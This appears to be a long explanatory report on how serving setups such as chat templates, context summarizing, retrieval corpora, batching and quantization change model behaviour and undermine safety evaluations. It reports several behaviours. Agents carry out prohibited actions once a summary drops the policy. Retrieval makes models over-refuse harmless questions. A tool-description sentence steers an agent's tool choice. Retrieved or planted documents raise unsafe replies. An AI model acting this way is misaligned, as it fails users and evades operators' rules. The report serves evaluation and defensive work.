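The developer of an open-weight model publishes a chat template with the weights, but each server's software has to apply it correctly. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a test of 4,000 requests to Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2. Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls, while an engineer's vLLM server produced 218.

The engineer found three causes:

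1. vLLM did not add the marker that opens the assistant's turn. For security reasons it passes a template only the settings that the template code explicitly declares, and Kimi's code had not declared this one. The model therefore often continued the conversation as plain text instead of calling a tool.
2. vLLM converted empty messages into a list containing an empty text item. Kimi's template expected plain text, so it copied the list's code into the prompt.
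3. Some earlier tool calls in the conversation had labels in a different format. The model imitated them, and vLLM's parser then discarded otherwise valid calls. Moonshot's service avoids this by renaming old labels before the model receives them.

After corrections to the template, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. More than 300 calls were still invalid, partly because the model called tools that appeared in the conversation but were not available for the current request. The engineer describes such calls as a known hallucination problem, so the remaining errors came partly from the model itself. Moonshot's service prevents these calls with a component that blocks the tokens for unavailable tools.

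Moonshot confirms in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* that Kimi K2 performs inconsistently across providers. Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that providers of open-weight models also differ in how much text they accept and how they implement the interface, but they did not measure reply quality.

An operator can't safely copy a chat template from another model, even a closely related one. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) used four models of different sizes from the same family. The two larger models' templates add an empty reasoning section before the reply. The smaller models had not seen that section in training, so the researchers kept each model's own template.

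### Tool descriptions

An agent, a model that acts through software tools, chooses among the tools by reading their descriptions in its prompt. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models two tools that did the same thing. They added one sentence to one tool's description, stating that the tool was the most effective for its purpose and that the model should call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then correctly used that tool in 78.3% of cases and the other in 10.5%.

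The order of the tools also affected which one the models used. With identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, while Qwen2.5-7B never correctly used the second. Faghih and colleagues therefore tested each edited description in both positions. The share of tasks that GPT-4.1 completed correctly hardly changed, so an accuracy score would not show that the model had switched tools. The switch would matter if the tools belonged to different companies or handled private data differently.

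### What the software keeps of a conversation

Long conversations eventually exceed the amount of text a model can process, so agent software shortens them. *CTXAgent* (2026) compares three coding tools. Claude Code removes old tool results and, near the limit, replaces the history with a structured summary. OpenCode and OpenAI's Codex both condense the history at a set length, and Codex keeps the most recent user messages. In each case, the next reply depends on text the user did not write and may never see.

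A summary can omit a rule that still applies. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) tested Claude Code's summarizing prompt with Sonnet 4.6 on 20 agent configurations from real use. One round of summarizing preserved 53% of the safety rules, and five rounds preserved 10%. On average, the later rounds lost a smaller share of the remaining rules than the first round did.

In *Governance Decay* (2026), agents from seven model families refused prohibited actions while the policy against them was in the conversation, but carried them out after a summary left the policy out. An operator can avoid this failure by keeping such rules in a system prompt that the software sends in full with every request.

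An agent can perform better when the software discards some of its history. *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026) tested agents that itemize expenses in business software. Agents that kept only the last five tool calls did better than agents with the full history, probably because old results described form fields that had since changed. Software can safely discard outdated form values, but not instructions that still apply, such as a standing prohibition.

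### Publishing system prompts

A published system prompt lets outsiders see what a company tells its model and compare versions. In July 2025 xAI found that its new model, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's views when users asked for its opinion. The company changed the prompt and published the edit on the code-sharing site GitHub. Willison (2025) pointed readers to a new line requiring responses to come from Grok's "independent analysis". Where a model is available without the prompt, researchers can also add or remove a line and measure the effect.

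Reading a prompt is not enough to predict its effects. Anthropic's employees knew the wording of their length limit, yet they did not find the harm in weeks of testing. Only one of the three changes to Claude Code was in the system prompt, so publishing the prompt would not have revealed the lower effort setting or the lost reasoning.

A published system prompt may also differ from what the model receives. xAI posted Grok's prompts on GitHub after the May incident, but the July fault came from code that inserted old instructions. An employee who bypasses review could change the live prompt without updating the public copy.

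Providers may also add text that they do not disclose. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) sent identical messages to two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro. The token counts suggested a fixed component of about 1,425 tokens, which could be a hidden prompt. A token count cannot show what the text contains, but it can show that a published prompt is too short to account for the total.

Other parts of a service can change behavior without appearing in any prompt, such as the filter that probably caused most of Claude's refusals in Weidener and colleagues' test. Su and colleagues avoided relying on OpenAI's models, citing undisclosed prompt processing and routing among several models. The engineer who debugged Kimi K2 regards the final sequence of token IDs as the only certain record of what a model received. Anyone running an open-weight model can inspect that sequence, but a company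 that publishes only its system prompt does not disclose it.

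## Changes in the documents a model retrieves

The text a model receives can change even when the system prompt does not, because many services add documents to each request. A bank that updates its fee schedule wants its assistant's answers about fees to change, but the update can also change answers the bank meant to leave alone and affect which requests the model refuses.

### From document to prompt

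Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) combines a language model with a searchable collection of documents, called the corpus. Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *When Knowledge Changes*, describe the standard procedure. The first three steps happen in advance and the last two happen with every request:

1. The software splits each document into short passages, called chunks.
2. An embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, so that chunks with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.
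3. A database stores the vectors as an index.
4. The same embedding model converts the user's request into a vector, and the database returns the k chunks whose vectors are closest to it.
5. The software pastes those chunks into the prompt, and the language model writes its reply.

A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| · |d|)

Here q is the request's vector and d is the chunk's. Real vectors are much longer than the two-number vectors in this example. Suppose a question about overdraft fees has the vector (0.8, 0.6) and the chunk with the current fee has (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, so their similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. If no other chunk scores higher and k is 1, the model receives the chunk with the current fee. The bank then publishes an article on avoiding overdrafts, with the vector (0.88, 0.47) and a similarity of about 0.99.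 The model now receives the article instead of the fee, although nobody edited the fee schedule.

Other changes can also alter what reaches the model:

| Change | Possible effect on the prompt |
|---|---|
| Removing a document | A less relevant chunk takes its place |
| Editing a document | The prompt contains a new fact, or the chunk drops out of the top k |
| Changing the chunk size | A rule and its exception end up in separate chunks |
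| Changing the embedding model | Every vector changes, so any ranking may change |
| Changing k | The model receives more or fewer chunks |
| Searching the live web | Pages and rankings change without any action by the operator |

Kim and colleagues made more than 28,000 such changes to the corpora, settings or retrieved passages of test systems. Each change had an expected effect on the answer. For example, reformatting an irrelevant document should leave the answer the same, and removing the evidence should change it to "I don't know." Depending on the dataset, 4.9% to 10.2% of the changes did not have the expected effect. The team chose which changes to test, so these rates do not measure how often ordinary updates cause errors. Together, retrieving more passages, re-ranking them and using a stronger model fixed 43.1% of the faults the team tried to repair.

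### How a larger index changes answers

*Same Agent, Different Answers* (Ning and Li, 2026) kept the model, prompt and retrieval settings fixed and expanded a web index from one part to seven. Each of 400 questions was asked twice with each index, because a model can give different answers even with identical documents. A judge model that did not know which index was in use decided whether two answers meant the same thing. Answers from the small and large indexes disagreed in 21.125% of comparisons, while repeats with the same index disagreed in 10.875%. The larger index therefore accounts for 10.25 percentage points of the disagreement.

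Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, but on 40 of the 400 questions the model gave the same answer twice with the small index and a different answer twice with the large one. On one question, it named the ship Devastator before the expansion and the Executor after it. On another, it answered "unknown" before and named the right actress after. The effect was smaller on 200 trivia questions, where five answers changed in this way and accuracy rose by 1.25 points. A sevenfold expansion is also much larger than a routine index update.

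Some corpora can change considerably and still contain most of the evidence needed to answer questions. *Still Fresh?* (2026) compared two snapshots of technical documentation and found that the later one still supported answers to 202 of 203 questions. Functions that had disappeared from one project often survived in a related one. The test did not measure what a model wrote from that evidence, and the paper notes that in a source such as Wikipedia the right answer itself may change.

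Adding current information to a corpus may not correct a model's answers if the old version stays there. *HoH* (2025), a benchmark that keeps current and historical documents side by side, reports that models frequently give outdated answers. If a bank uploads a new fee schedule without deleting the old one, its model could therefore keep quoting the old fee.

### When a document contradicts the model

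Models usually follow a document that contradicts what they learned in training. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 questions, such as who directed a film, and put one false sentence before each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Without the sentence, the five models had answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so the false sentence often had no correct answer to replace. But Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the sentence 98.7% of the time even on the best-known third of the facts.

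The models adopted the false answer less often when they had answered the question earlier in the conversation. GPT-5.5 then switched to it for 94.6% of the most obscure facts and 71.0% of the best known. The instruction in the prompt had an even larger effect. When the instruction was to rely only on the document, all five models followed the document essentially every time. When it was to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed the document 6.1% of the time, Claude 7.6% and DeepSeek V3 70.8%. An edit to the system prompt can therefore change how much a corpus update affects a model's answers.

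When a retrieved document contradicts what a model learned in training, the model may not tell the user. For *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) wrote convincing documents supporting wrong answers to health, psychology and economics questions that all five of their models normally answered correctly. On multiple-choice versions, the models usually adopted the document's answer. Across these questions and two older test sets, the models pointed out the contradiction in only about a third of replies. In more realistic writing tasks, they flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, which a user is also least likely to question. Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open-weight models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the reply. Anyone who can plant a document in the corpus can exploit this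 deference to retrieved text.

### Unsafe replies from harmless documents

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested whether models are safer when they answer from an encyclopedia than when they answer from memory, using eleven models and 5,592 harmful questions. For each question, BM25, a keyword-based search method, fetched five paragraphs from English Wikipedia. Each model answered once without documents, once with instructions to use only the documents, and once with permission to use its own knowledge as well. A classifier, Llama Guard 2, labeled the replies.

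Eight of the eleven models gave unsafe replies markedly more often with retrieval. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe replies rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and these replies spread from 7 of 16 risk categories to all 16. Letting models use their own knowledge made little difference. The table separates the questions by whether the retrieved paragraphs were harmful.

| Model | Unsafe without documents | Unsafe with harmless documents | Unsafe with harmful documents | Share of unsafe replies that came from harmless documents |
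|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 63.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% | 81.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% | 84.2% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% | 89.5% |

Harmful documents were about four times as dangerous for Llama-3-8B as harmless ones, yet most of its unsafe replies came from harmless ones. The reason is that 94.7% of the retrieved sets were harmless. The law of total probability adds up the two routes to an unsafe reply:

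P(unsafe) = P(unsafe | harmless) · P(harmless) + P(unsafe | harmful) · P(harmful)

= 0.079 × 0.947 + 0.315 × 0.053

= 0.0748 + 0.0167 = 0.0915

The harmless documents account for 0.0748 of the 0.0915 rate, or 81.8%. If an operator removed every harmful paragraph and the model then behaved as it did with harmless ones, the rate would fall only from 9.2% to 7.9%.

An and colleagues read a sample of these replies. Sometimes the model put harmless information to a harmful use, such as turning a passage about police tracking cars by GPS into advice on using GPS to evade pursuit. In other cases it added harmful details from its training, even though the prompt told it to use only the documents. One document was enough to change a model's behavior, and adding more generally made the behavior worse.

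The 81.8% may be somewhat too high because the team counted a set of documents as harmful only if two judge models labeled it harmful. Some sets that only one judge labeled harmful were therefore counted as harmless.

A low rate of unsafe replies can also be misleading. Gemma-7B seemed safe largely because it was bad at finding information. When given harmless documents, it gave unsafe replies to only 2.2% of questions, a lower rate than without documents. But it also declined 22.2% of ordinary questions whose answers were in the documents, while no other model declined more than 4.7%.

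### Relevant documents and unrelated ones

In An and colleagues' test, retrieval made the prompt longer, introduced the topic and sometimes supplied the answer, all at once. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) separated these factors by giving five open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, random harmless articles, articles on the same topic that did not contain the answer, and one that did contain it. The researchers supplied the articles directly, so a poor search could not make a model look safe. The table shows how often replies contained the specific harmful answer.

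| Model | No documents | Random | On-topic | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 2.0% | 8.7% | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 0.3% | 4.3% | 41.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 0.9% | 18.8% | 90.7% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 3.2% | 12.7% | 41.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 2.3% | 17.3% | 82.9% |

Three safety classifiers also voted on whether each reply was harmful, regardless of whether it contained the expected answer. By this measure too, every model gave harmful replies most often when it had the exact answer, and harmful replies were least common overall with random articles. On-topic articles left the rates for Gemma, Llama and Ministral at about their original levels or lower, and raised Phi's slightly. Only Qwen's rose clearly. When asked how to disperse a chemical agent, Qwen refused without documents, but with on-topic articles it noted that they lacked the information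 and then listed steps anyway.

These results confirm that harmless documents can lead to unsafe replies, but suggest that the effect depends more on the model than An and colleagues' results imply. They also qualify the earlier conclusion that the model that is safest without retrieval will probably be the safest with it. Phi and Llama stayed the safest, but Qwen went from third safest without documents to least safe with on-topic or exact-answer articles.

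The results with random articles are evidence against the idea that a long prompt alone weakens refusals. However, the prompt told models to use their own knowledge when they had no documents and only the documents when they had some. That instruction probably caused part of the drop with random articles, since the models gave missing information as the reason for many of their refusals.

A study of web pages also suggests that a page's relevance affects how readily models comply with harmful requests. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) had eight open models fetch a page before answering a harmful request, and scored the replies from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average was 1.80 without a page, 1.72 with an unrelated page and 2.66 with a relevant one. Even relevant pages with arguments against the harmful act raised the average to 2.25.

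Three of the models also appear in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, and the two studies' results for them agree. With pages that opposed the act, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 1.97 to 2.90, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 1.76 to 1.93 and Gemma-3-12B's fell slightly. The increase was at most 0.09 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, but 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) had earlier concluded in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* that the loss of safety hardly depends on what a model retrieves. In their tests, giving five models a Wikipedia search tool lowered refusal rates on two harm benchmarks by 7 to 29 points. Replacing Wikipedia with web search in the same software changed refusal rates much less, with effects ranging from a 13-point fall to a 5-point rise. Both tools look for pages relevant to the request, which may be why switching between them mattered less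 than adding search.

### Harmless questions refused

Retrieved text can also make a model refuse harmless questions. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) paired harmless questions with three, five or seven passages, some of them harmful. For example, a question about evaluating chest pain might come with sound medical steps and a passage about a fake medical certificate. Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions, while Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%.

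Llama rarely refused when all the passages were harmless, and refused more often as the number of harmful ones grew. It refused chemistry questions most often, followed by medicine and law. The team inserted the harmful passages deliberately, so the 53.4% figure does not predict how often a normal corpus would cause refusals. But the results show that a few harmful passages can make an assistant refuse legitimate questions without any change to its safety settings.

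Maskey and colleagues reduced Llama's refusals to 4.3% by shifting its activations toward those it produces when it answers harmless questions. They chose the strength of the shift using some of the test questions, which may make the result look better than it would on new questions. The main figures also cover only harmless questions, so an operator would still need to check that the model refuses harmful ones.

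### Testing and recording the corpus

A safety test of the model alone does not show how it will behave with the passages that real requests retrieve. Such a test can underestimate or overestimate the risk. In An and colleagues' study, models answered ordinary harmful questions more often with retrieval, but most of the adversarial prompts the researchers had optimized against Llama-3-8B without documents failed once documents were present.

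Testing a model with its documents helps, but the result applies only to the version of the corpus tested. A model that declines a request because its documents lack the answer may comply after someone adds a page that contains it, as the difference between results with random articles and exact-answer articles in *RAG-Safety-Bench* suggests.

An operator can make such changes traceable by keeping dated copies of the corpus and recording the chunk size, embedding model and k used to build and search each index. Saving the passages retrieved for each request also helps to locate a fault. If the new index returns different passages, an engineer can give the model the old ones again. If the old answer comes back consistently, retrieval caused the change; otherwise the cause is in the model, the rest of the prompt or the server. Ning and Li took a similar precaution by running every search twice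 and confirming that the passages matched exactly before generating answers, so differences between repeats could not come from retrieval.

An operator who keeps both the old and new versions of an index can run the same questions several times on each before releasing the new one, and can restore the old one if important answers get worse.

An operator whose service searches the live web cannot restore last month's pages. *LongSearchEval* (2026), a test of web-searching models, keeps excerpts of the pages its models cited, because the originals may change, redirect or disappear. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) replaces live search with a fixed corpus that people have checked. Both methods make a past test easier to examine or repeat, but neither can show what the live web will return to the next user.

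## Whether safety evaluations hold across serving configurations

An operator who freezes the corpus, the prompt and the software can repeat a safety test exactly, but the result describes only that configuration. A developer may test a model once before release, and other companies then serve the same weights in many ways. Whether the result holds for their deployments depends on how much the configuration changes the model's behavior, which the original test did not measure.

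### What a test result assumes

Suppose a developer tests a model with harmful requests in configuration A, and an operator serves the same weights in configuration B. Let r_A and r_B be the shares of requests that get an unsafe reply in each. An operator who relies on the developer's test assumes that

r_B ≤ r_A + δ

where δ is the largest increase that the change of configuration could cause. The test gives an estimate of r_A but no information about δ. That has to come from running both configurations, or from evidence about similar models and similar changes.

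How small the difference has to be depends on the claim. If u of the n requests change from a safe reply to an unsafe one, and s change from unsafe to safe, then

r_B = r_A + (u − s) / n

| Claim based on configuration A | Condition for it to hold in B |
|---|---|
| About 5% of these requests get an unsafe reply | u and s are nearly equal |
| Each request gets the result recorded for it | u and s are both zero |
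| None of these requests gets an unsafe reply | u is zero |

An average safety score is the easiest result to transfer between serving configurations, because replies that change from safe to unsafe are offset by replies that change the other way. This offsetting can't happen when the claim is that a model never gives unsafe replies. If configuration A produced none, any reply that changes category under configuration B must go from safe to unsafe.

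Such a claim is also weaker than it sounds before anyone changes the configuration. If each independent request has a probability p of getting an unsafe reply, the chance of seeing none in 500 requests is (1 − p)^500. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.006

If a model answers all 500 test requests safely, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 0.6%, which allows up to about 6,000 unsafe replies in a million similar requests. The limit is higher if many of the 500 requests are rewordings of one another, because they are then not independent.

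Changing the configuration raises this limit. If other evidence shows that the responses to at most 0.5% of such requests change from safe to unsafe, the limit in configuration B is 0.6% + 0.5% = 1.1%. Confidence in the combined limit is also lower, at 90% if each of the two limits holds with 95% confidence.

### The paired flip test

The most direct way to estimate the difference is to send the same requests to both configurations and compare the two results for each request. In an invented example, an evaluator sends the same 1,000 harmful requests to both.

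| | Safe in B | Unsafe in B |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe in A** | 942 | 8 |
| **Unsafe in A** | 6 | 44 |

The rate of unsafe replies rises only from 5.0% to 5.2%, but 14 of the 1,000 results changed, with eight becoming unsafe and six becoming safe. An evaluator can check whether the flips favor one direction with McNemar's test, which ignores the 986 unchanged results. If flips in either direction were equally likely, 14 flips would split at least as unevenly as 8 to 6 about 79% of the time, so these show no significant direction. A split of at least 12 to 2 would be needed to reach the usual 5% threshold. The eight new unsafe replies matter regardless of the test result.

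Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. The 95% confidence interval for the net change is −0.5 to +0.9 points. If the evaluator had sent a different set of 1,000 requests to each configuration, the margin of error would have been about ±1.9 points, because some of the difference could have come from the choice of requests.

Some flips come from sampling, or from rounding that varies with the server's load, rather than from the change of configuration. Either can make two runs of configuration A give different results. An evaluator can correct for this by also running A twice, as Ning and Li did with their web indexes.

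The judge is another source of false flips. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful replies ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across 12 versions of the instructions to a single judge model. Most of this variation came from rewording the instructions without changing their structure. An evaluator who used different judge instructions for A and B could easily mistake the effect of the wording for an effect of the configuration. Even a fixed judge makes mistakes on borderline replies, so a person should read the pairs whose labels changed. In the example, that means reading 28 replies instead of 2,000.

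### Does batching change refusals?

Rounding should affect only refusals that are already close to compliance, so changing the batch size should flip few refusals. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested this in four studies, all with greedy decoding.

The first study ran three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters in batches of 1 to 32 requests. It included knowledge and reasoning questions as a control, because changes on safety prompts alone could mean that a model's output is unstable in general. Safety results changed in 0.51% of comparisons and control results in 0.14%. In a smaller replication with prompts chosen for their sensitivity, the rates were 1.68% and 0.42%. Batching seemed to change safety results about four times as often as capability results.

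Most of that signal came from scoring errors. Kadadekar read 63 of the apparent flips and found only 17 genuine changes in behavior. In the others, the automated scorer had misread the reply, for example when a model refused in different words. The corrected rate is about 0.16% of results, which is close to the uncorrected rate for the control questions. One person did the review, so the exact figure is uncertain.

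In a second study, of 15 models and 127,224 records, the difference between safety and capability flip rates disappeared. Safety results flipped 0.94 times as often as capability results. The flip rate on safety prompts ranged from zero to 2.39% across models. The type of safety training did not predict this rate, but the share of replies whose text changed at all did, with a correlation of 0.91. Some correlation is inevitable, because a result can't flip unless the text changes. But comparing texts requires no judge, so it is an easy way to find the models that need a closer look.

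The third study tested whether the safety of a reply depends on the other requests in its batch, which on a commercial server usually come from other customers and could in principle affect it. Kadadekar varied the content of the other requests in batches of eight and found no overall effect. But the study could reliably detect only changes of at least 4.7 percentage points, about 29 times the corrected flip rate from the first study, so it rules out a large effect but not a small one. The requests were also confirmed to have run together in only 22.1% of cases.

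The flips in these three studies do not consistently favor one direction.

| What varied | Flips toward unsafe | Flips toward safe |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size, three models | 26 | 18 |
| Batch size, 15 models | 81 | 159 |
| Other requests in the batch | 28 | 3 |

The first row comes from an automated check done before the manual review. If the flips are independent, the 28 to 3 split is very unlikely to be chance, and it deserves a larger follow-up. But 31 flips is a small sample, and the much larger study found the opposite tendency.

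In the last study, Kadadekar reran 55 prompts whose results had seemed to flip in the first study, using one H100 server. With vLLM's standard kernels, 22 results flipped, but with batch-invariant kernels no results flipped and no text changed. This is good evidence that batch-dependent rounding caused those 22 flips. The other 33 results did not flip again even with standard kernels, so a list of sensitive prompts from one server may not predict well which prompts are sensitive on another. Batch-invariant kernels don't make a model safer, because the reply they make repeatable may be the unsafe one.

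Kadadekar concludes that operators should test refusals with the batch setting and kernels they use, but only after testing the effect of quantization, which is usually much larger. The four studies covered small models on one or a few GPUs. They give no direct evidence about models with hundreds of billions of parameters, or about services that use sampling.

### How much retesting a change deserves

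One position is that every configuration in public use needs its own safety test. The main argument is that the same change, such as four-bit quantization, a new engine or a set of harmless documents, can barely affect one model's refusals and considerably change another's. An operator who has not measured the effect on a particular model has little basis for assuming it is small.

The argument against repeating safety evaluations for every configuration is that most changes are too small to justify the work. There are also too many configurations. Even three engines, four number formats, three effort levels and five system prompts make 180 combinations. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate length for most evaluations of serious risks, so repeating one 180 times would be impractical.

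Repeating a test may also tell an operator little when the effect is small. If batching flips 0.16% of results, a repeat with 500 prompts has a 45% chance of containing no flips. An operator worried about such a small effect would do better to remove it with batch-invariant kernels or allow for it with a safety margin.

The cost argument is convincing for evaluations that need experts or long agent tasks, but not for a short paired test. Kadadekar's study of quantization used 468 safety prompts for each version of a model, which a single GPU can process quickly for models of the size tested. An operator can run such a test after every substantial change and use the result to decide how much more to test.

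The cut-offs in the following table come from *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which measured how the software around a model changes its safety scores. It treats a loss of up to 2 points as acceptable, 2 to 5 as small, 5 to 10 as moderate and more than 10 as large. The responses listed in the table are suggestions based on the evidence about each kind of change.

| Increase in unsafe replies | Example | Reasonable response |
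|---|---|---|
| None, and every reply is identical | Batch size, with batch-invariant kernels | Keep the earlier result |
| Under 2 points | Batch size, with standard kernels | Keep the earlier average, but report the flips and read each new unsafe reply |
| 2 to 5 points | The Q4_K_M format in the worst of six small models | Repeat the automated safety tests |
| 5 to 10 points | The choice of engine for a model that often complies with jailbreaks | Also repeat the expert attacks |
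| Over 10 points | Some 4-bit versions of small models | Evaluate the configuration as if it were a new model |

An operator should choose the row by the upper end of the confidence interval, not by the estimate, because a test with 100 prompts might show no increase and still be compatible with an increase of several points. *Safety Under Scaffolding* similarly cautions that a score in its best band does not prove two configurations equivalent.

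These tiers suit average rates. For the most dangerous requests, such as those for help with biological weapons, one confirmed flip toward an unsafe reply justifies repeating the full evaluation, even if the average rate has not changed.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* also borrows a measure from medicine, the number needed to harm:

NNH = 1 / (increase in the rate of unsafe results)

One setup it tested splits a task among several calls to the model and combines the answers. This setup had a number needed to harm (NNH) of 14, or one additional unsafe result for every 14 prompts, an increase of about 7 percentage points. The study recommends publishing the NNH with every safety score, calculated for the way people are expected to use the model. The NNH would show the effect of a change more clearly than two separate scores, but it is usually calculated from the net change, which subtracts the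 replies that became safe from those that became unsafe. In the example with 1,000 requests, the net change gives an NNH of 500, although eight requests, or one in 125, received a new unsafe reply.

### What the European rules require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these rules took effect on August 2, 2025, with enforcement due to begin a year later. Developers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) or by another method.

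Several of the Code's commitments concern the tested configuration:

- Evaluations have to match the model's expected use, for example by giving it equivalent tools and surrounding software.
- Results have to be valid outside the test environment. A developer can support this by documenting how that environment differs from real use.
- The developer's report to the EU's AI Office has to describe the versions on the market, include the system prompt, and compare scores across versions and evaluation settings.
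- The developer has to update the report if a change seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. If the change is deliberate, the update has to come before the release.

The Code's examples of material changes are further training, new tools and more computing power per request. It does not mention quantization, number formats or inference engines. The Code should be interpreted in line with its purpose of reducing risk, so a 4-bit version that lost most of its refusals would probably still count as a material change. But a developer who never tested the 4-bit version might not know there was anything to report.

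The Code also lets a developer skip some requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed, and the same comparison could apply to two versions of one model. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on quick benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless increases. This condition makes sense for dangerous capabilities, since a model that knows less about weapons can give less help with them. But it does not protect against lost refusals, because a quantized model that is slightly less capable and much more compliant would meet it. The developer would have to rule that model out under a separate condition, that there are no known differences likely to increase the risk materially.

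Capability results also transfer across configurations better than refusal results. A developer can test capabilities in the strongest configuration, with the most reasoning and the best tools, and treat the result as an approximate upper limit for weaker ones. No configuration, including the strongest, can be treated as the worst case for refusals, because more reasoning makes some models refuse more and others less, and lower precision can also shift refusals in either direction.

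### How government evaluators choose a configuration

Anyone can serve an open-weight model in their own way, so an evaluator has to choose a configuration. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. It chose the FP8 version because Z.ai, the Chinese developer, seemed to serve that version to its own users. CAISI warns that tests through Z.ai's service or other companies' servers may give different results, "especially for security and safeguards evaluations".

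To check its setup, CAISI reproduced the scores that the developer, Z.ai, had published for a science test and a mathematics test. This check would expose many faults, such as a broken chat template, but it is weak evidence about refusals, because a quantized model can keep its scores on such tests while refusing far less. Z.ai had published no safety scores for CAISI to reproduce. Comparing the FP8 and 16-bit versions on the same harmful requests would have been a better check.

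The prompt also affected scores in the assessment. CAISI used the format that Z.ai recommends for mathematics answers, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. CAISI's benchmark of malicious hacking requests has only 30 items, so each counts for 3.3 percentage points. A model that refused all 30 could still have a true failure rate of up to 9.5%, at 95% confidence. A test this small can detect large differences between models, but not a small effect of the serving configuration.

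CAISI ran its safety tests on the American models with the filters their public versions have, but tested GLM-5.2 with no added filters because people who host it themselves would get it that way. This is a sensible way to compare what each model's users would encounter, but it does not isolate the behavior of the weights, since a filter may have blocked some of the requests to the American models.

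The same difficulty affects larger rankings. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) compared 121 models on safety, security and privacy under conditions they describe as identical. But they reached proprietary models through the developers' services, with content filters on, and ran open-weight models in containers on their own machines. The open-weight models' scores therefore apply to those containers, and the same models might score higher or lower on another company's server.

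Evaluators sometimes have to test a model before its final configuration exists. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered a model that Moonshot AI had released on July 16, with the weights not due until July 27. People who later downloaded the weights could choose engines, number formats and system prompts that the assessment had not covered.

### How often evaluators report the configuration

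Guidance for evaluators now covers many of these details. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the advice of ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU. It recommends recording the provider, the sampling settings, the reasoning effort, whether safeguards were on, and any known details of how the model was served. It lists quantization, engine bugs and faulty chat templates as reasons a model may perform below its normal level, and describes the risk as greatest when evaluators host the model themselves.

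The recommended check is weak, however. Evaluators should compare their results with published scores using an exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions, as the guidance suggests, but so few would reveal only a severe fault. The guidance also excludes tests of refusals and does not rank the precautions for evaluators with little money.

Researchers often don't follow this advice fully. Only 36% of the papers Pape and colleagues counted named the inference engine. CAISI's reports are more complete but still have gaps. For example, CAISI (2026) gave no number format in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model.

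| Detail | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | H200, B200 and B300 | H200 and B200 |
| Number format | FP8 | Not given |
| Inference engine | Not given | Not given |
| Sampling settings and system prompt | As the developer recommends | As the developer recommends |
| Check of the setup | Two capability tests | One capability test |

No similar count seems to exist for system cards, the reports that developers publish with their models. The closest evidence is the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight developers' disclosures about their test settings with the EU's requirements. It records details such as flexible token limits in hacking tests and scores based on five attempts. These details concern how hard a developer tried to bring out a model's abilities, and don't show whether the tests used the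 same number format and engine as the public service.

Outside testers may not receive the final weights. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that OpenAI gave outside assessors early checkpoints of GPT-5 Thinking as well as the final launch candidates. An early checkpoint has different weights, so a paired test of serving configurations can't establish that its results apply to the released model. Reflection AI set a better example of disclosure by reporting separate refusal rates for Beam's original and served formats.

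## Detecting a change from outside the provider

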